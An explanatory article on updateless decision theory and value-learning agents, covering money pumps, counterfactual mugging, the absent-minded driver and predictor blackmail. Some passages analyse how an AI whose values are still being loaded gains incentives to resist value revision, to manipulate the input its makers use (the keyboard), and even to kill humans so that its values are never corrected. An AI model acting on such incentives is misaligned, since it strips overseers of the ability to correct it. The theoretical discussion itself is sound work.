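# Updateless decision theory and agents that must act before their values are settled

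## Agents that act before their values are settled

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai first described on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An agent that follows UDT uses its initial beliefs and goals to choose one complete rule of behaviour, then keeps to that rule whatever it later observes. In value loading, also known as value learning or value selection, an agent acquires or revises its values while it is already acting. The two seem incompatible, because UDT requires a goal fixed from the outset, which an agent still loading its values does not have.

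One example recurs in the literature on value loading. A machine can either bake someone a cake or cause deaths. Its makers consider one of these good, and the machine assigns equal probability to each possibility. It can ask them which one before it acts, with no penalty for asking. The LessWrong post *Cake, or death!* names the problem after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, and Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) works through the same case. The machine clearly should ask. Whether it does depends on how its designers have represented its uncertainty about values, and at least two seemingly natural representations produce a machine that prefers not to learn the answer.

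### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. A machine might value only cakes, at one unit of utility each. If an old oven yields two cakes for certain, and a new one yields three cakes with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2, the old oven has an expected utility of 2 and the new one has 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A machine that maximises expected utility therefore uses the new oven, despite the risk of getting no cake.

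The standard justification for using that rule rather than a more cautious one goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they derived the rule from four axioms about preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, likes A at least as well as C.
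- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the agent's options as the agent does. The axioms restrict the pattern of preferences but not their content, so a machine that wants as many deaths as possible can satisfy them as easily as one that wants cakes.

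The scale of a utility function is also open, because an agent makes the same choices if every utility is multiplied by ten or increased by five. This causes no problem with a single utility function. But the machine in the example has two candidate functions, and somebody must decide how much a unit of one weighs against a unit of the other before the machine can add them together. The example stipulates one unit per cake and one per death. An early LessWrong article on value loading, credited to Daniel Dewey, lists summing utility functions among the unsolved parts of the project.

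The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a traveller prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, and would pay a $50 taxi fare to move from any of these cities to the one she prefers. Starting in San Francisco, she pays $50 to reach Oakland, another $50 to reach San Jose, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. She is back where she began, $150 poorer, and her preferences still favour taking another taxi to Oakland. A loss with no compensating benefit, and no chance of one, is called a pointless loss, and a series of trades that produces one is called a money pump.

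Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds the circle from three options, A, B and C. The agent swaps A for C and C for B at no charge, then pays a small sum to swap B for A. It has paid for something it could have kept for free. The book's definition requires that the agent know in advance which decisions it will face, so ignorance of them can't explain the loss. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump aimed at agents that look ahead, which might be expected to refuse the first trade.

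Writers disagree about how much this proves. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong post, lists several assumptions the argument needs, including that each option has a slightly worse version the agent still prefers to the next option in the circle, and that past trades don't influence present preferences. The taxi story fails if the traveller remembers in San Jose that she has paid twice and decides to stay there. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which doesn't need these assumptions, from the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent will satisfy the axioms, which does. The post says a crucial assumption behind that claim is probably false.

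That author's example is the money pump for completeness, the axiom that matters most here. A machine that has not yet settled between cake and death can naturally be described as neither preferring one to the other nor being indifferent between them. In *Model of unlosing agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) sees nothing wrong with such gaps, arguing that an agent has no reason to develop a preference between two outcomes it knows to be impossible. AlexMennen, a commenter on the same post, holds that something without complete preferences hardly makes sense as an agent. Armstrong's point seems right for outcomes that never come up, but it is less helpful when a machine must soon choose between cake and death.

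### Plans that survive until the morning

An agent's preferences at different times can also conflict. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. A person is dynamically inconsistent if, for example, she sets an alarm for six, convinced that an early start is worth the lost sleep, but at six prefers another half hour in bed and presses the snooze button.

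Staying in bed because of new information, such as waking with a fever, would not have been a lapse, because the plan she favoured the evening before, stated in full, would have included "unless I am ill". A plan that specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe is a policy. UDT is dynamically consistent because the agent chooses a policy once, using its original beliefs, and then follows it.

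People who expect to want to sleep in put the alarm clock on the far side of the room the night before. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences has a similar motive to constrain its later choices or to prevent the change. A machine whose makers are about to revise its values has this motive too, and it may be far better able than a person to act on it.

### Why build a machine with unfinished values

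The makers of such a machine presumably want it to learn their values because they cannot write them down in full. Even a simple instruction like "bake cakes for people" needs exceptions for guests with diabetes and for eggs that belong to a neighbour, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Armstrong calls coding values directly very challenging and warns that mistakes could have serious consequences. Learning, which he compares to the way children acquire values, gives the programmers a chance to notice and correct errors. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also starts from the premise that nobody can specify concretely what "beneficial behavior" means, so agents will need some reliable way to learn what to value.

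London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a formal argument for learning values before acting. They extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of expected utility theory that attaches both probability and desirability to propositions, to cover an agent refining its own values. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine has strictly positive expected utility, and they summarise rational choice as refining and then maximising. A cake-or-death machine that expects to lose by asking must therefore fall outside their conditions.

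A machine needs some values even to pause and ask questions, because asking is an action. Armstrong points out that an agent with no values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. The machine must therefore start with interim values, but most values would give it a reason to resist their revision, since an agent usually gets more of what it wants by continuing to want it. The problem is worse if the machine learns while it acts, because its interim values then govern everything it does, including how it treats the people it is learning from.

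Armstrong and Dewey write the choice rule of a value-loading agent in the same form. The agent takes the action *a* that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible world, including whatever the agent will do in it, and *u* is a candidate utility function. *C(u)* is the claim that *u* is the correct one. Inside the square brackets, the agent takes one world, multiplies the utility each candidate gives that world by the probability that the candidate is correct there, and adds up the results. It then weights each world's total by how likely that world is, given the evidence and the action, and sums over all worlds.

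Armstrong uses the word "correct" without taking a position on whether there are moral truths, and by a moral fact he means only a fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its values. The agent learns values entirely through P(C(u) | w), a value map fixed at the start that determines which values count as right in each possible world. Dewey's simplest case is a machine that trusts its programmers completely. The cake function has probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. Armstrong's version also allows an agent to remain unsure of the correct values after it has gathered every morally relevant fact.

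### Unsure values and changing values

"A machine that learns its values" can describe two kinds of machine. The first has a fixed aim, to do whatever its makers really want, but is unsure which values are right. The second has values that change. For example, it might pursue deaths until its makers send a certain signal, and cakes from then on.

Uncertainty about values and a later change in values lead to different behaviour when the machine can predict what it will be told. Suppose it works out on Monday that its makers will say "cake" on Tuesday. If it is unsure of its values, it leans towards cake on Monday, since good evidence about what its makers will say is already evidence about what they want. If its values merely change, it goes on pursuing deaths until the signal arrives. The agent in Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) acts on its old values until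 the switch, even when it knows the switch is coming. When a commenter raised this objection, Armstrong agreed, writing that an ideal moral reasoner could not predict changes in its own moral system and that he had settled for the weaker condition of an agent that does not care about such changes.

Another commenter on the post asked why anyone should settle for less, since an agent with beliefs about what is valuable gains nothing by tampering with the answers, just as nobody changes a physical fact by controlling the news about it. Armstrong replied that moral facts are not physical facts, and that whether an agent gains by tampering depends on the rule for learning them. If the rule is that a thing is bad if and only if a human says so, a machine can ensure that nothing it likes will ever turn out to be bad by killing all the humans. The commenter proposed having the machine model people's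 wishes as the cause of their words, so that it would learn nothing about their wishes from words produced by threats.

That remedy works if the designers can define the machine's values in terms of the wishes themselves. As a third participant remarked, it is much easier in an early system to tie values to an input that the programmers control, but the machine can interfere with that input. The two kinds of machine are therefore not sharply distinct. Even if a machine is built to be unsure about its makers' wishes, it can change its own values by gaining access to the keyboard if its value map refers only to what they type.

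### Four designs and a question

Four designs for such an agent recur in the debate. The naive value changer judges its future actions by its current values, even though its values will have changed by then. Armstrong's indifferent agent receives a compensating adjustment to its utility whenever its values change, so that it neither gains nor loses by its own measure. Armstrong also proposed the unlosing agent, which starts with incomplete or cyclic preferences and uses its record of past choices to avoid pointless losses. The updateless value loader is a UDT agent whose single utility function contains a value map, so that it prefers more cake in worlds where its makers want cake and more deaths in worlds where they want deaths.

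This last design is closer to the ordinary value-loading formula than its name suggests. A reader of Dewey's article noticed that the sum inside the brackets depends only on the world, so it is a single utility function written in a complicated way. If a fixed function can already account for everything the agent might learn about its values, the purpose of the other designs is unclear. Dai raised this with Armstrong in a comment on the unlosing-agents post, asking what advantage an unlosing agent that loads its values has over a value loader built on UDT.

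## How updateless decision theory chooses

To answer Dai's question to Armstrong, we need to know exactly what a UDT agent does. Dai described the theory in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which does not yet use the word "updateless". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post describes what people later called UDT1.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code and to an input string containing everything it remembers and perceives, and it must return an output string, which is its action. To compare possible outputs, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. The output the algorithm returns for a given input therefore affects what happens everywhere it receives that input, whether in the agent's own body, in a copy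 of the agent, or in the calculations of someone predicting what the agent will do.

### The rule, step by step

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the version that Dai settled on in 2010. It amounts to four steps.

1. The agent lists every policy it might follow. A policy *f* assigns one action to each observation the agent could receive, and an observation includes all of the agent's memories.
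2. For each policy, the agent estimates how likely each possible history of the world would be if it followed that policy.
3. It computes the expected utility of each policy and picks the policy with the highest, *f\**.
4. Only now does it look at its actual observation *X*. It performs *f\*(X)*, the action that the chosen policy assigns to *X*.

The formula for the third step is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

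The sum runs over all histories. Here *E* is a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, and *U(E)* is the utility of that history. *M(f, E)* is the probability that *E* happens if the agent follows policy *f*. For any one policy, these probabilities add up to 1.

Dai calls *M* the agent's "mathematical intuition". Even an agent that knew the program of the universe might be unable to work out all the consequences of its choice, and would then have to guess. Dai leaves open how it should guess. Strictly, *E* in McAllister's formula is a list with one history for each program that the universe might be, and *U* scores the whole list. If what the agent wants in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another, the score splits into a probability for each universe and a utility for what happens there. One can then read *E* as a single history, which is enough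 for the examples below.

The person who sets her alarm for six will wake up either well or feverish, and in either case she can get up or stay in bed, so she has four policies. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of a fever, getting up is worth 5 to her if she is well and −10 if she is ill, and staying in bed is worth 0. Always getting up has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. Getting up unless she is ill has 4.5, never getting up has 0, and getting up only if she is ill has −1. She adopts "get up unless ill" because it has the highest expected utility, then takes her temperature at six and follows the policy. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations, and two actions with ten possible observations give 1,024.

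### The repair of 2010

Dai's 2009 version had no list of policies. A UDT1 agent took its observation *X* and asked, for each possible action *Y*, how the world would go if its algorithm returned *Y* on receiving *X*:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

This agent doesn't update either, because the sum still covers histories in which it never observes *X*. But it fills in its policy one entry at a time. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best complete policy, since the algorithm accounts for the connections between its copies. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample.

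Someone runs two copies of the agent, shows one the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to answer A or B. Each copy receives $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies can't communicate, and both want the largest possible total.

A UDT1 agent that sees the number 1 has to judge what its algorithm will answer on seeing the number 2. It might think the other copy is equally likely to say A or B, so that each answer has an expected total of 0.5 × $20 = $10. Or it might think that two copies running the same reasoning will give the same answer, so that A and B are both worth nothing. Either way the two answers tie, and they also tie for the copy that sees the number 2. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

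Dai's repair, UDT1.1, compares complete policies. Answering A to both numbers yields $0, as does answering B to both. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each yield $20. Alphabetical order can break this tie here, because both copies go through the same list and stop at the same entry, "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks at its number and gives the answer the policy assigns. This depends on the copies having the same program and goals.

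A designer could also make UDT1 succeed by choosing an *M* under which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will answer B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will answer A. Both would then answer correctly. But the designer would have solved the game beforehand and built the solution into *M*, which has to be a general procedure for judging consequences. Nothing in the description of the game favours one of the two winning arrangements over the other.

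### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong in March 2009, is the usual example of a problem in which refusing to update changes the choice. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You did not know about this arrangement until now, and you will never meet Omega again.

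| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. A UDT agent compares policies by their value at that point, so it pays. The agent still gives heads and tails equal weight after Omega announces the result, as the 2010 LessWrong post *another attempt to explain udt* explains.

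Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. In Dai's post, which writes the problem as a short program with heads and tails swapped, the agent pays as long as paying makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. At Nesov's stakes, an increase of just over one percentage point is enough, because one per cent of $10,000 is $100.

Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two best-known decision theories, refuse to pay. A causal agent judges an action by what it would bring about, and an evidential agent judges it by what it would be evidence for. Both start by updating on their observation of tails, so they give heads a probability of zero. Paying now can't cause Omega to hand out a prize for heads, and it isn't evidence that the prize is coming, because the agent has already ruled out heads. Both agents therefore value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

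The day before, the same agents would have agreed to pay, because with the probability of heads still at one half, the agreement is worth $4,950 under either theory. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* concludes that both theories are dynamically inconsistent in this problem. Either agent would gladly have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing to pay, an arrangement Nesov mentions, but would have regretted signing once the coin came up tails.

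Nesov rules out the contract by having the victim learn of the game only after the toss. He rules out a second meeting because the prospect of one would give the victim an ordinary reason to pay. The LessWrong wiki article *Counterfactual mugging* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that someone who faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve the odds of winning in the next round. The article adds that causal decision theory seems to recommend the same.

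An agent that chooses among policies won't necessarily pay. If it compares the two policies after learning that the coin landed tails, it scores paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that acting as you would ideally have precommitted to act requires both choosing a decision rule instead of a single decision and not conditioning on your observations.

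UDT also departs from causal decision theory in problems where there is nothing to observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with two identical programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent that believes its twin will cooperate with probability *p* expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever *p* is. A UDT agent assigns zero probability to histories in which the same program returns two different outputs for the same input. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

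### Why the agent keeps to its plan

UDT is dynamically consistent because the formula for EU(f) contains the policy, the agent's initial beliefs and its utility function, but not the observation *X*. Suppose an agent chooses *f\** at the start, later observes *X*, and reconsiders. It evaluates the same policies with the same *M* and *U*, so each gets the same score as before and *f\** again comes out best. If several policies tie, a fixed tie-breaking order selects the same one as before. The action *f\*(X)* is therefore both what the agent planned to do on observing *X* and what it now judges best. The argument also holds after any further observation.

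This does little more than restate the rule, which makes the agent consistent by keeping its observations out of the evaluation. The proof also assumes that *M* and *U* stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent whose utility function changes while it acts. The updateless value loader therefore needs a single utility function that already contains its value map.

### When updating makes no difference

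The person with the alarm clock didn't need UDT, because if she wakes with a fever and has no plan, she compares −10 with 0 and still stays in bed. Soares and Fallenstein note that choosing a policy and conditioning on observations are often equivalent. They are always equivalent under two conditions.

- Perfect memory: whenever the agent makes a decision, it remembers everything it has observed and done.
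- Separate branches: what the agent gets in one course of events never depends on what it would have done in another.

Consider a single decision first. Let *P(w)* be the initial probability of a world *w*, let *x(w)* be what the agent observes in that world, and let *u(w, a)* be the utility of taking action *a* there. Because the branches are separate, the utility in *w* depends only on the action the agent takes in *w*. The expected utility of a policy is then

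EU(f) = Σ_w P(w) × u(w, f(x(w)))

Now group the worlds by what the agent observes in them. For any world in which it observes *x*, the probability *P(w)* equals *P(x)* × *P(w | x)*, the probability of the observation times the probability of the world given that observation. Hence

EU(f) = Σ_x P(x) × [ Σ_w P(w | x) × u(w, f(x)) ]

Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, the action for that *x*. Changing that action leaves the other brackets unchanged, so the best policy maximizes each bracket separately. The bracket for *x* is also the expected utility that an updating agent calculates after observing *x*. Apart from ties, the two agents therefore take the same action after every observation with nonzero probability.

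For a series of decisions, the proof works backwards from the last one. At that point, an agent with perfect memory knows everything it has observed and done, so the argument for a single decision applies. The proof then replaces that decision with the expected utility of making it well, so the decision before it becomes the last one. The same steps are repeated back to the first decision.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), a paper on rules that turn data into decisions, gives a version of this argument. It shows that a rule that is best under a prior is also best after the data arrive, except perhaps for data with zero probability. If the rule were not best for some data with positive probability, changing its decisions on those data alone would raise its overall score, so it couldn't have been best under the prior.

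Dai's 2009 post includes an example that meets both conditions. Someone draws balls one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent says 5/10 at the start, 4/9 if the first ball is red, and 3/8 if the second is red too. An agent using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, gives the same numbers, but the UDT agent reaches them by comparing complete rules for turning past draws into predictions.

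Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition of separate branches. The agent's winnings on heads depend on *f(tails)*, the action it would take on seeing tails, so it can't maximise the heads and tails terms separately. The absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a driver who can't tell two exits apart, breaks the condition of perfect memory. Changing how an agent estimates where or when it is doesn't always help. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some problems no faithful theory of such beliefs leads a causal agent to the policy that was best beforehand.

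A theorem from economics appears to conflict with calling the updating agent inconsistent. *Conservative Updating* (2021) credits Ghirardato (2002) with the result that, within a standard expected-utility framework, an agent updates by Bayes' rule if and only if it satisfies two axioms, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires that if two plans differ only when some event occurs, and the agent prefers one of them beforehand, it still prefers that plan after learning that the event has occurred. Consequentialism requires the agent to disregard what either plan would have produced had the event not occurred.

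The dynamic consistency axiom doesn't apply to paying and refusing, because they differ on heads as well as on tails, so the conflict disappears. An updating agent can satisfy both axioms and still abandon the plan it judged best. The UDT agent violates consequentialism. Even after it learns that the coin landed tails, it prefers the plan that costs it $100, because of what that plan would have earned on heads.

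Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that choose policies outperform agents that condition on observations wherever the two differ. An agent that chooses policies can always choose to act like an updating agent, but an updating agent can't always imitate one that chooses policies. Their claim is correct if performance is judged by the agents' initial beliefs, but those who would refuse Omega reject that standard.

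### Does the payer simply lose?

A person who pays Omega gives up $100 knowing they will get nothing in return. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the argument from equal chances no longer applies, because Omega has already tossed the coin and the person has lost. Another proposed a case in which Omega might have revealed how to build a friendly artificial intelligence on heads, but the coin came up tails and it now asks you to murder fifteen people. A UDT agent commits the murders if its utility function made the gamble a good one before the toss. One reply was that anyone who seems to receive such an offer is more likely to have gone insane. That may be good advice, but it leaves open what to do if the offer is real.

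The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes a close relative of UDT. In one of his cases, an agent can see the contents of two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only the second. Taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Almost all who take only the second box leave with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz nevertheless holds that taking both is the rational choice. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

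Defenders of paying often appeal to what the agent would endorse on reflection. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega telling you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter adds that being that sort of person means actually paying when Omega asks.

Soares and Fallenstein make a similar argument about machines that can rewrite their own code. An agent using causal decision theory should, by the theory's own standards, stop using it when about to face a problem in which it performs poorly. They add that this wouldn't matter if the agent switched to a satisfactory theory, but the one it would adopt still performs poorly in problems that began before the switch, such as those in which someone already has a copy of the agent's original code. LessWrong's article adds the practical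 concern that a dynamically inconsistent AI has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

These arguments make a good case that, before the coin lands, it is better to be someone who would pay than someone who would refuse. Schwarz could accept this, since he agrees that people who take one box tend to end up richer. He denies that a profitable disposition makes each act that comes from it rational, and the appeal to reflection mostly assumes that it does.

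A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging avoids the loss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who pays in both cases ends up $9,900 richer either way, and someone who refuses in both gets nothing. A causal agent still refuses, because paying doesn't cause the prize. An evidential agent might pay, if it takes its answer on heads as evidence of what it would have answered on tails. The case counts against causal decision theory, but it doesn't settle Nesov's original problem, where a payer loses money on tails.

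Other defenders of paying concede that it isn't in the agent's interest at the time, but compare it to honouring a commitment. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the relevant consideration as something like "cooperating with your past self". It places this consideration outside decision theory but says it leads to the same recommendations. Few people find it absurd to keep a promise even when doing so costs money and brings nothing in return.

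A reader of Nesov's post gave an everyday comparison. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you. Only two tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000, and Bob picks the losing one. Some readers agreed that you owe him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that nothing in the story makes the prize depend on your willingness to repay him.

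It is hard to treat the payment as a commitment because Omega's victim never made one. The victim would have agreed to pay if offered the deal before the coin toss, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a hypothetical agreement is binding. The designer of a machine is in an easier position because she chooses before the coin lands. Soares and Fallenstein observe that even causal decision theory recommends building agents that act differently from causal agents in such problems. The designer's choice depends on her prior beliefs, since refusing is the better policy if the machine has more than about a one in three chance of meeting, instead of Omega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to those who would refuse.

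### Resolute choice and binding

Philosophers proposed ways to keep to a plan well before Dai's post. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted it, even where it would choose differently if it started afresh. An agent can also bind itself, by making later departures from the plan impossible or heavily penalised. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) examined infinite series of decisions in which every step seems right but the whole series ends in disaster. They argued that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves. Christopher Meacham (2010) rejected that defence, and Soares and Fallenstein credit him with a decision procedure similar to Dai's. Resolute choice requires a plan that the agent has actually adopted, and binding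 requires an opportunity to do it in time. Omega's victim has neither, but a UDT agent would not need them, because it follows the policy that its initial beliefs favour even if it has never thought about the situation before.

Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to show that an agent can get the chance to bind itself too late. A researcher who can predict an agent from its source code has a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent can bind itself to refuse before the researcher obtains its code, it does so, and he doesn't release the virus.

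Suppose instead that the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself. The causal agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect what he predicts from the old code, and would only stop it from choosing the smaller loss later. In some models of the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A causal agent that chooses policies without updating still pays the researcher, because it too treats the prediction as beyond its control. A UDT agent treats the prediction as a consequence of the same algorithm it is running. Its best policy is to refuse to pay, and since the researcher can predict this, he never releases the virus.

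## Decisions when an agent does not know which copy it is

Forgetting can make a UDT agent and an updating agent choose differently, even without Omega or any other predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Any plan he makes in the bar must therefore give the same instruction for both exits.

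"Always leave" gets him 0 and "always drive on" gets him 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* each time he meets an exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would be worth 1.25.

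A UDT agent does the same calculation at the exit as in the bar. Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* models the trip as a short program that calls the driver's algorithm at each exit he reaches. The algorithm computes which rule gives the highest average payoff for the whole trip, which is to leave on one third of its random inputs. It never estimates which exit it is at. The policy formula scores complete histories, so the driver at the first exit and the driver at the second both count, through the effect of their shared rule on the trip.

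### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose an updating driver has planned to drive past both exits. He is certain to reach both, so when he reaches one, he gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the one he is at. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on to the motel is worth 1. He therefore wants to drop his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learnt nothing that he didn't already expect when he planned in the bar.

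The trouble persists if he may randomise. A driver who follows the best plan always meets the first exit and meets the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips the first exit makes up 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of the exits he meets, so his credence, or degree of belief, that he is at the first is 0.6. Now let him choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one. From the first exit the new *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². From the second it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. He therefore maximises

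0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

and gets *p* = 1/3. By his own reckoning the change raises his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who uses 1/3 at both exits averages only 1, no better than if he had always driven on.

His mistake was to hold the credence fixed while changing *p*, which it depends on. A credence of 0.6 assumes that he drives on two thirds of the time. If he drives on one third of the time, the credence is 0.75, which makes *p* = 1/2 look best, and that changes the credence again. The revisions converge on *p* = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the only plan that such a driver never wants to change, and its expected payoff is about 1.19. One commenter on Dai's post let the credence vary with *p* inside the formula and found a maximum at *p* ≈ 0.53. The commenter explained that this sum counts a trip past both exits twice, although the trip pays only once.

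### One exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the economics paper whose title Dai borrowed, deny that there is any paradox. In their view a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there. He should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at *p* = 2/3 and compare his two options:

- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

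The options tie, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the same calculation and a proof that a best plan always passes this test. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample for agents whose indistinguishable situations don't sort into separate groups.

The repair keeps the driver from abandoning a good plan but does little to help him find one. When leaving and driving on are tied, he would be just as content to leave for certain, and only the plan specifies leaving one time in three. If he can't randomise, neither of his two plans passes the test. If he always drives on, leaving just this once looks worth 2. If he always leaves, he knows he is at the first exit, and driving on once would get him home. Yet "always drive on" is the better plan. Dai asks why the economists didn't simply have the driver recompute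 the plan at each exit. His guesses include that this seemed too obvious to publish and that it ignores the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) also resisted the repair, asking in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* why a driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They accept that committing to the best plan is the right norm, but say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

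### When updating agents keep to the best plan

Aumann and his colleagues pair causal decision theory with credences based on frequency. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed how this pairing and one other relate to the best plan. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give the definitions and prove the results again in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

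The causal agent holds its behaviour on other visits fixed and uses generalized thirding, which weights each place by how often the agent expects to be there. The evidential agent assumes that whatever it does now it does on every visit, and it uses generalized double halving, which considers only whether a course of events brings the agent to such a place at least once. Every trip brings the driver to at least one exit, so reaching one doesn't change an evidential driver's estimate of how the trip will end. When he considers a new *p*, he assumes it applies at both exits. He therefore maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² again and chooses 2/3.

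A best plan always satisfies the evidential agent, in the sense that it sees no gain in departing from the plan, and any plan that satisfies the evidential agent also satisfies the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. In a counterexample that Tewolde and colleagues give, a plan is worth

5 × L × R × X + R × Y

An agent may face an early choice twice without knowing it. It can play L, R or a third move that earns nothing, and at a later choice it plays X or Y. Always playing R and then Y is worth 1. The evidential agent keeps this policy because changing only the early choice doesn't help if it never plays X, and changing only the later one doesn't help if it never plays L. Yet tossing a coin between L and R and then playing X is worth 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25. The UDT1 agent had a similar weakness when its copies saw the numbers 1 and 2, because it also chose its policy one entry at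 a time. The causal agent can even keep playing the third move followed by X, which is worth 0, because changing its move on a single occasion never produces both an L and an R.

Comparing complete plans avoids these traps, but it can take a lot of computation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) nonetheless recommends judging AI systems and teams by the value of their behaviour as assessed before they start acting. One reason is that an agent reasoning from its present position would need beliefs about being in places that its plan never leads to.

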